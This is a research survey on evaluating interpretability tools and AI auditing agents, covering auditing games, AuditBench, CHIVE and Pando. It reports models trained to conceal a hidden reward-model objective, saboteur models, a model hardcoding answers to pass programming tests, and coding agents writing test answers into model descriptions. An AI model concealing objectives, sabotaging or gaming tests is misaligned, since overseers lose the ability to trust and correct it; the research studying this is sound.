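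The steering of Claude supports Bau's side better. According to Google DeepMind, the project began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. So the team behind the main success story for proxy tasks doesn't plan its research around them. The Google DeepMind researchers reply that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, so others shouldn't count on the same results.

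They concede much of the objection. They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they think there is too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They advise researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task or prediction that would confirm the insight. Someone who finds none can extend the period once. Orgad and colleagues also accept that some research should have no immediate use.

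The remaining disagreement is about proportions, and neither side has data to settle it. A two-week limit seems sensible for an experiment that takes a day to run. It would be a bad rule for someone building a research tool that takes much longer to develop, and the Google DeepMind team allows more time for slow work such as designing new kinds of model.

Bau also thinks that expanding human understanding matters more than detecting deception, and that researchers do too little to expand it. He would therefore keep human readers for explanations even if no safety task needed them.

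### Better scores without understanding

Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two ways to judge interpretability research: by whether researchers learned something real about a model, and by whether a chosen metric improved. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than changing its prompt, but under the new strategy both have to compete on the same metric. Yogesh expects researchers to abandon work that teaches them about models but loses on that metric, until only an improved metric counts as progress.

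The post *an ambitious vision for interpretability* gives a practical reason for understanding why a safety technique works. Someone who changes a program's settings at random until an error disappears doesn't know when the error will return. Likewise, a safety technique that works for unknown reasons may fail on the next model without warning.

Google DeepMind answers that a task can measure understanding. For example, investigators have to discover something true about the model to succeed in a hidden-goal test. Researchers can also test a prediction derived from their explanation. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, the model should stop refusing them once researchers remove that direction. The team considers it essential to compare a new method with simpler ones, but considers such comparisons less important when the contribution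 is an insight.

A correct prediction supports an explanation more when the prediction would be unlikely to come true if the explanation were wrong. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being right and, if it is right, its prediction has a 90% chance of coming true. If the prediction would have an 80% chance of coming true even with a wrong explanation, success raises the chance that the explanation is right only to 53%. If it would have a 10% chance instead, success raises the chance that the explanation is right to 90%. Many alterations can damage a network enough to change its answers, so researchers should predict a specific change and what will stay the same.

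Researchers who want full understanding have stricter tests. In one, they write explanations of when a model's features activate, use the explanations to simulate the activations, and put the simulated values into the model. If the explanations are correct and complete, the model should perform as well as before. But the post on an ambitious vision reports that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones to compare techniques. The Google DeepMind team would judge this work by its results on tasks too.

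The team's answer shows that downstream tasks can measure understanding, which addresses part of Yogesh's objection. But he worries mainly about what companies and funders will reward, and they may still reward a better safety score more than a correct prediction.

### Null results on downstream tasks

When a tool fails on a downstream task, researchers have to sort through the same five assumptions as after a failed user study. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, people generally could not identify the style triggers. These triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, so there was something to find. But the synthetic images may not have captured the style, or may have captured it in a form that people didn't recognise.

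Casper's team also gave the images to CLIP, a model that can match images with other images or descriptions. If CLIP had recognised the styles, that would have shown that the images contained the information needed to identify them. But CLIP generally did worse than people, so its failures are no more informative than theirs. A better control would be to show a group of people clear, hand-made examples of each style. If they chose the right option, the problem would probably be the synthetic images.

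For downstream tasks, the assumption that readers don't already have the information becomes the assumption that simpler methods haven't already solved the task. In the shutdown investigation, the researchers found the cause by reading Gemini's reasoning. Even a perfect tool for examining its internals could have added almost nothing, so a null result there would not have shown a flaw in the tool. To learn what such a tool can do, researchers need tasks on which the simpler methods fail.

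Even when a test doesn't involve people reading explanations, its result depends on how well researchers use the tool. For example, autoencoders may have failed to beat a simple vector at steering Claude because their features were poor, or because the researchers picked the wrong feature or changed it by the wrong amount.

A study can also have too few test cases, which recruiting more people won't fix. A thousand people took the trojan test, but they all saw the same 12 trojans in the same network. Another thousand would make the scores for those trojans more precise but wouldn't show whether the ranking of methods holds for other trojans.

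A developer choosing a tool for a job may not need to know which assumption failed. If the tool doesn't help in a test that closely resembles the job, the developer can use something else. The tool's builders do need to know, because a visualisation that misses the style needs a different algorithm, whereas one that people misread may only need a caption.

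## The argument for AI auditors in place of human readers

When people misread an explanation, researchers can rewrite it or give it to a different reader. Some researchers now want that reader to be an AI auditor. Their argument would be:

1. Human readers are a bottleneck, because people can't read enough to keep up with large models.
2. An AI agent can read far more than a person, including output that no person would find legible.
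3. Researchers can measure an agent's uplift from a tool as often as they like. (Uplift is the gain in a reader's performance with a tool over the same reader without it.)
4. People can check the agent's conclusions.
5. Therefore researchers should build interpretability tools for agents and test the tools on agents.

Null results with people support using AI auditors only when the explanations contained useful information that people failed to use. In the furniture experiment, this was true of LIME's weights, which a neural network used much better than people did, but not of SHAP's scores, which lacked the information the task required. If the highlights from the research group's technique are like SHAP's scores, giving them to an agent won't help.

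### Hubinger's proposal

In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) proposed training a language model to find faults in other language models. He started from the auditing game, a test in which investigators try to discover a behaviour that someone planted in a model. In a version that Chris Olah's team at OpenAI had used, one researcher altered a network, for example so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools.

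Hubinger's version for language models has three human players:

- The judge specifies how the model should behave and later scores the audit.
- The attacker modifies a model so that it breaks the specification in a way the auditor might miss.
- The auditor examines the modified model, without seeing its training data or the original model, and describes what is wrong with it.

He would let the auditor run the model on any input. A rule against this would make interpretability tools necessary by definition, and he wanted to test whether the tools were useful.

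The ambitious step was to automate the auditor. A language model would be trained on many pairs of a modified model and a correct description of the modification, and later on human scores of its audits. It would also need information about the model under audit as input, such as samples of that model's text or even an encoding of its weights. Hubinger expected the first automated auditors to be much worse than people.

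He worried about deceptive models that behave well whenever anyone tests them, and he thought overseeing such models would require other models that could understand them. User studies played no part in this reasoning, so someone who shares his worry has a reason to build AI auditors even if explanations help people a great deal.

### Automating the explanations of single neurons

Premise 1 is easiest to defend for the work of producing explanations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. They also automated the scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as follows:

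1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the explanation to another language model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations on a set of texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

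The procedure is forward simulation applied to one neuron, with a machine as the reader. A high score shows that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active, but not that it captures what the neuron contributes to GPT-2's output. For that, the team had a stricter score:

Ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much GPT-2's output changes when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. D(average) is how much it changes when the neuron's average activation replaces them. If the first change is 0.01 and the second is 0.04, the score is 0.75. An explanation that is no better than a constant scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which tracked this score reasonably well.

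OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and scores fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. A shortage of human labour had clearly been one obstacle, since no group of people would have written 307,200 explanations. But automating the work still left most of the neurons unexplained, possibly because many neurons do several unrelated things that no short description could cover.

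The team also worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that helped the simulator but meant nothing to people, so they asked people to compare explanations. People preferred the ones with higher scores. Researchers who build tools only for agents would have no reason to make this check.

### Agents that run experiments

GPT-4 had to explain each neuron from the texts it received. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that can gather more evidence. MAIA uses a model that handles text and images, and it writes short programs to investigate a unit in a vision model. It can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test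 whether the wearer matters.

For a quarter of the units, human experts wrote their own descriptions with the same tools. To compare these with descriptions from MAIA and an older labelling method, the researchers had a language model turn each description into seven image prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not. They pooled the prompts from all three sources, and another language model picked the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers then generated the images and measured the unit's response. Pooling exposes incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs will look irrelevant, yet its image will activate the unit.

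MAIA beat the older method on all three vision models and was often about as good as the experts. It still needed people to steer it, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's interface for a newer model, and in *AnyBottle* (2026) a MAIA agent labels visual concepts after up to 25 rounds of experiments.

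CLIP generally did worse than people in the 2023 trojan benchmark, but unlike these agents, it couldn't propose a trigger, paste it into a photograph and see what the network did. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do now.

### Models designed for agents to read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, went further and designed models for agents to interpret. They used coding agents to invent new kinds of statistical model for tables of data, such as records of people's incomes. Each model prints a text description of itself. A language model reads only that text and answers questions about the statistical model, such as what it would predict for a given input or which input would produce a given output. The share of correct answers is the statistical model's interpretability score.

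Over nine runs, the coding agents produced 467 models. One of them predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, the best existing model in the comparison, and scored 71% on interpretability, compared with TabPFN's 17%. Ordinary linear regression scored 69% but was much less accurate.

The researchers then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents, which had to answer questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o graded their work against analyses by human experts. All four agents improved, by between 8% and 73%, and the one with the strongest underlying model improved least. The result is more convincing because of a placebo-like control, in which the instructions used the same words to recommend an established package of interpretable models. The scores of the three agents with reported figures then changed by between −2.4% and +3.4%.

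This is good evidence that the choice of reader should affect how researchers design an explanation, but weaker evidence for the claim in premise 2 that agents can use output no person would find legible. The successful models mostly had short descriptions, with few features, shallow trees or rounded numbers, which is what designers have long recommended for human readers. The test may have favoured short descriptions because the language model had to answer from the text alone. An agent that could run code on a long description might do much better with it. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the new models.

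Designing for agents also brings back the problem of faithfulness, because a poor explanation can get a high score from a machine reader, just as it can satisfy a human one. Some of the new models print a simplified equation but make their predictions with a more complicated one. In others, the coding agents had written the answers to the test questions into the descriptions. The researchers caught this by holding back 157 of their 200 questions, on which these models did much worse.

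### A game that people can play only once

An auditing game tests tools on a task closer to a safety problem. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with human teams. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which is meant to score responses as human judges would. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models make 52 particular mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes. It exploited the other five as well, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

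Four teams looked for the problem without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three uncovered the objective by finding the documents about reward models. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The fastest team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search of the training data would have worked too.

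The game showed that an audit can succeed, but not which tools made the difference, because there were only four teams and they varied in size and experience. Even the apparent value of the training data is uncertain. If the data made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

Researchers would normally repeat the experiment, but these participants now know the answer, so a team that found the planted objective with an autoencoder can't fairly test how hard it is to find without one. New teams would have to come from a small pool of experts whose skills vary. The old teams could search for a new planted objective, but it might be easier or harder to find than the first, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the tools.

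Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, used AI agents in place of the teams. Every run starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can compare runs with and without a given tool. Their investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

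A rough calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose a tool doubles the success rate from 13% to 26%. For 80% power, the number of runs needed with the tool, and again without it, is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.26 × 0.74) / (0.26 − 0.13)² ≈ 142

Premise 3 is the strongest part of the argument. It is true because researchers can run an agent 284 times but could not recruit 284 expert teams.

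The result would still apply only to one agent and one planted objective. More runs can't show whether the tool helps with other objectives, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on 56 altered models. The result also wouldn't show that the tool helps people. Bricken and colleagues point out that their agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. A tool that keeps notes might greatly improve such an agent without helping an expert. Bricken and colleagues report that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning the game, but they had developed the agent on that game, so it may do worse elsewhere.

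### Right answers from memory

Agents have no memory of earlier runs, but they may still draw on what they learned in training. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits in language models. They gave it the parts of circuits that human researchers had already analysed, mostly attention heads, which move information between words. The agent ran experiments to work out what each part did. On six tasks, its explanations matched the published ones fairly well.

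One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it could list the parts and their functions, although it had given no sign of recognising the task during the analysis. For another circuit, it could guess roughly the right mechanism. An agent that already knows the answer may do just as well without a tool, and the null result would then be no evidence about the tool.

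Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, accuracy barely fell, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the pattern in the mixed results.

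Planted objectives avoid this problem at first, because nobody has published the answer. But once researchers describe a game online, the description can enter the training data of later models, and an agent built on one of those models might already know the answer. To reuse a game, researchers would have to keep its solution private or plant new objectives regularly.

Published explanations can also be a poor standard because the experts were sometimes wrong. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues examined 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word or word fragment received the most attention only 42% of the time. Scoring the agent against the published label would have penalised it for disagreeing with that label.

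One proposed test needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Researchers can therefore check an agent's grouping of heads by comparing the effects of swaps within and between groups. On a scale where higher is better, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than the experts did. The test covers only the grouping, so an agent could pass it and still misdescribe what every group does.

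The agent also did no better than a single Claude prompt containing a fixed set of experimental results. Haklay and colleagues think the agent's ability to test its own ideas is still an advantage, one that comparing only final answers misses. But a buyer who cares about the answers would eventually want to see that ability improve them.

### Errors that the auditor and the model share

An auditor may have the same blind spots as the model it examines, especially if both come from one company or learned from similar data. If both have the same false belief, the auditor will find nothing wrong when the model repeats it. In the experiments on circuits, for example, GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones, but it also showed signs of knowing the sentence-completion circuit from memory. If an agent and a judge have read the same paper, they can agree regardless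 of what the experiments show.

Repeating an audit helps less if the auditor tends to make the same errors each time. Suppose an auditor finds the fault in half of its audits. If it has a 50% chance on every model, five audits of the same model will all miss the fault about 3% of the time. But if it always finds some kinds of fault and never finds others, five audits will miss just as many faults as one. The overall success rate is 50% in both cases, so researchers need to look at the results for each model separately to tell them apart.

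Using auditors from several developers should help, as long as their training differs in the relevant ways. Planting many kinds of faults would reveal some of the blind spots. People also share errors. In the trojan benchmark, for example, participants generally failed to identify the style triggers. The objection therefore supports combining different auditors, including humans, rather than preferring people in general.

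### Who checks the auditor

If AI auditors replace human readers, someone still has to decide whether to believe the auditors. When an auditor reports that a model has a hidden objective and gives its reasons, the report is itself an explanation that a person has to read. A second AI auditor could check the first, but then someone has to decide whether to believe the second.

This would matter less if people could recognise a bad report. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even without trying to deceive anyone, because much of alignment research is hard to supervise.

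In practice, people are still closely involved. Bricken and colleagues have another agent that searches for worrying behaviour, but a person must review the many transcripts it produces. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. This was a fairly easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes automating the analysis but having experts in fields outside AI ask the questions, read the explanations and order corrections.

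The regress stops when the auditor reaches a conclusion that a person can confirm without trusting the auditor or following its reasoning. In one of Bricken and colleagues' examples, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that an altered model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. A sceptic can put the same question many times to both the altered model and an unaltered one. If only the altered model keeps recommending bottled water, the finding is sound, even if the agent's reading of the internals was wrong.

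Other conclusions can have the same property. An auditor can point to the training documents that caused a behaviour, specify an edit that should remove the behaviour without changing anything else, or predict how the model will answer new questions. Predictions are particularly useful for claims about objectives, because a single habit, such as favouring bottled water, is not in itself an objective. Marks and colleagues inferred that their model had a general objective because it exploited mistakes that they had not trained it to exploit. An auditor who claims to have found an objective should be able to predict such behaviour before anyone has seen it.

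Some faults can't be checked this way. Hubinger worried about models that misbehave only when given something easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which anyone can confirm by multiplying them. An auditor might discover this fault in the model's internals but have no example to show, because nobody can find the factors needed to trigger it.

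A report that nothing is wrong has no example to show either, so the person has to rely on the auditor's record. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious fault, and that the auditor finds 42% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model is faulty is:

0.10 × 0.58 / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

An auditor that found 90% of faults would reduce the chance to about 1%. Both figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, a small set of documents stated the fictional mistakes, and the teams with access to the data won by finding those documents. If a fault came from millions of ordinary examples, there would be no such documents to find.

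## What happened when AI auditors were given interpretability tools

In 2026, researchers measured how often AI auditors succeed with and without interpretability tools.

### Audits of 56 altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from the language model Llama 3.3 70B by planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and half from fictional documents that described it. The researchers also used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to its behaviour, which produced four classes of 14 models.

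The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if another language model judged any guess correct. The researchers tested 13 configurations, consisting of ordinary chat alone and chat with each of 12 additional tools. They ran 16 audits of each model in each configuration, or 11,648 in all.

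With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Three black-box tools let it write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a piece of plain text outside a conversation. When the agent operated these tools itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of audits. When another language model wrote a varied set of inputs and passed all the results to the agent, the success rates rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% respectively. Most of these gains came from the models that had learned from documents. Text completion exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of those models, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how they had learned.

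The agent also tried five white-box tools. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active in the model. The logit lens converted activations from partway through the model into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described those activations in ordinary sentences. The other two tools were steering vectors. One was meant to make the model more honest, and the other came from comparing revealing and ordinary openings to a reply.

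These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the class of models that was easiest to audit. On a second class the rate changed by less than a percentage point, and on the other two it fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The classes are equal in size, so the average effect across all 56 models was close to zero.

The honesty vector pulls this average down. It cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and the second steering vector were the most useful, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder did little for any class. But with 896 audits in each configuration, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points between any one tool and ordinary chat.

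The sparse autoencoder did seem to help a lot in auditing one model, which was sceptical about regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 1.5% of such comparisons, so one case among 56 models could be luck. Luck is less likely, however, because the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

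The agent did even better on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box tools. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may do worse on a new model.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced relevant evidence but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

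The agent often neglected useful tools or used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Tools also distracted the agent. In one configuration, it could read summaries of earlier conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing program that mostly tests for high-stakes misbehaviour such as sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 planted behaviours. The summaries helped the agent detect excessive deference to users (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but made it worse at detecting a strong concern for animal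 welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). The honesty vector caused a similar problem by leading models to admit to faults they did not have.

In other audits, the agent saw the right evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

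All three causes concern whether the reader can extract and use the information, which is the fourth of the five assumptions that a study tests together. Text completion shows how much this assumption can matter. It did not help the agent until another model operated it, and then it became the best tool in the study. A researcher who had tested only the first version would have reported a null result and might have abandoned the tool. Part of the gain may have come from more questioning, since the second model's work did not count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens.

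White-box tools might improve with similar help, but the researchers had already filtered the outputs of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle in several stages. They expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

An agent in AuditBench has to search for a behaviour, decide what to ask and recognise the answer, and it can fail at any of these. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, set a simpler task. They told the agent what a model had done and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would make a difference. The behaviours came from a procedure called CHIVE, which finds and investigates surprising things that models do without any special training:

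1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, collect 30 new responses and count how many show the behaviour.
4. Turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs.
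5. Ask a predictor, another language model, how likely each claim is to be true, with and without an interpretability tool.

In one conversation, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returned 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic.

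The predictor had to estimate the probability that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits with clear results, counting a claim as true if the rate had changed by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed by at most 15. The false claims were not easy to dismiss, since the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

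This is counterfactual simulation, the task that Hase and Bansal gave to students, but with a machine making the predictions. In the baseline condition, the predictor read only the conversation. In each of the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of the model's activations at a chosen word.

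The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
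| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly made Gemini's worse. The study was also large enough that a gain of much more than 0.03 looks unlikely for Opus and GPT-5.5. If we treat the claims as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference between two scores is about ±0.03. The real interval may well be narrower because every predictor judged the same claims, although claims from the same investigation are not fully independent, which could widen it.

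The researchers tried hard to make the tools work. They varied how often Opus could use each tool and how many words it could examine at a time, which moved its score by between −0.012 and +0.004. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions and settings for each tool. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on a model that reasons before it answers. None of this produced a gain. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so the team is unlikely to have wanted these tools to fail.

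### Descriptions without causes

Giving the predictor a tool changed its yes-or-no answer for between 8% and 16% of claims, depending on the tool, but the corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the output of the natural-language autoencoder. They took 479 claims about Gemma whose edits did change the behaviour, so there was a causal link to report. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but a language model that checked them found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). The figure was still only 1.2% when the descriptions covered every word of the conversation, so the predictor's choice of words to examine was not the problem.

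For randomNum, descriptions of this kind might include the parameter names and the range of values. They would be accurate, but the predictor would still have to guess that Gemma got the range wrong because of the names, and it could guess this nearly as well from the conversation alone.

Weaker hints of a causal link were common. The researchers found at least one for 47% of claims whose edits mattered and for 30% of claims whose edits did not. Predictions based only on these hints scored 0.60, while a predictor that read only the conversation scored 0.77. Adding the hints to that predictor's estimates improved its score by only 0.001, because its estimates already reflected nearly all the information in the hints.

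The natural-language autoencoder also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the same habit can help or hurt. In the first, a user asked Gemma for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The tool's descriptions never mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor concluded, correctly, that the added statement would have no effect.

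In the other case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions were full of famous streamers, the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc" when the default was changed. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

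### Which assumptions failed

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read every description they asked for and did the task well without a tool. CHIVE therefore weakens the idea that null results arise only because people read explanations poorly. It doesn't refute that idea for any particular study with people, because crowdworkers saw highlights and heatmaps rather than descriptions of activations.

CHIVE most directly suggests that the second assumption failed, that the explanation contains the information the task requires. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations contained almost no explicit causal statements. The third assumption, that the reader lacks the information, also failed for most of the hints that were present. Karvonen and colleagues did not run this analysis on the other two tools, so the evidence about why those tools failed is weaker.

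The fourth assumption may have failed too. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the same tool that left Opus and GPT-5.5 almost unaffected, so some of the harm depended on the reader. A better reader might learn to give such descriptions less weight, but that would only return its score to the baseline. To beat the baseline, it would need to find a useful signal that the other models had missed.

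The test could also have left little room for improvement, which would violate the fifth assumption. Some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without making the edit. The researchers separately trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. On new claims, the trained model scored within 0.03 of Opus reading the conversation. That score may be close to the limit, since extensive training and a much stronger model both led to about the same result, but the agreement could also be a coincidence.

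### A tool that measures influence

If missing causal information is the problem, tools that measure how much each part of the input influences the output should do better. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this prediction. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Every input listed ten facts, and each rule used one to four of them. GPT-5.1 received ten decisions and wrote a rule that might explain them. GPT-4.1 then used this rule to predict 90 more.

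The table covers models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The last column combines how many of the relevant facts GPT-5.1 named with how many irrelevant ones it avoided naming. Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient attribution, and circuit tracing maps how features affect one another inside the model.

| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | Correct predictions | Score for naming the right facts |
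|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Only the two attribution methods helped the auditors. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what the tools' scores depended on in the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores and 19% in the ordinary gradient scores, but no more than about 2% in the sparse autoencoder or logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used that fact to decide.

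These are feature attributions, the same broad family as the highlights that failed to help people predict the hotel-review classifier. Here they helped a machine reader, on a task with only ten labelled facts and a simple rule. The gain in correct predictions was modest, just under the 5-point threshold that the research group with the highlighting technique might set. The gain in naming the right facts was much larger, because predicting correctly also requires working out the exact rule. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching. It tested 78 variations and gained another point or two, but found no new source of useful information.

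When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to explain their decisions truthfully, reading those explanations produced 81.8% correct predictions, more than any white-box tool, but an auditor cannot assume that a model's explanations are truthful.

### Limits of the test

CHIVE covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other ways of changing a model's internals because a predictor that could intervene might reproduce the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their result therefore isn't evidence against the most successful use of internals described so far, in which Anthropic steered Claude to suppress its awareness of being tested. AuditBench allowed steering, with mixed results.

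The researchers also suggest that activations may not contain the causal information, in which case tools would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. That may be so, but circuit tracing failed in *Pando*, which shows that examining circuits is not enough by itself. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information and better tools could extract it, perhaps after training on data from CHIVE. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem how to change the tools, or the way agents use them, so that agents clearly benefit.

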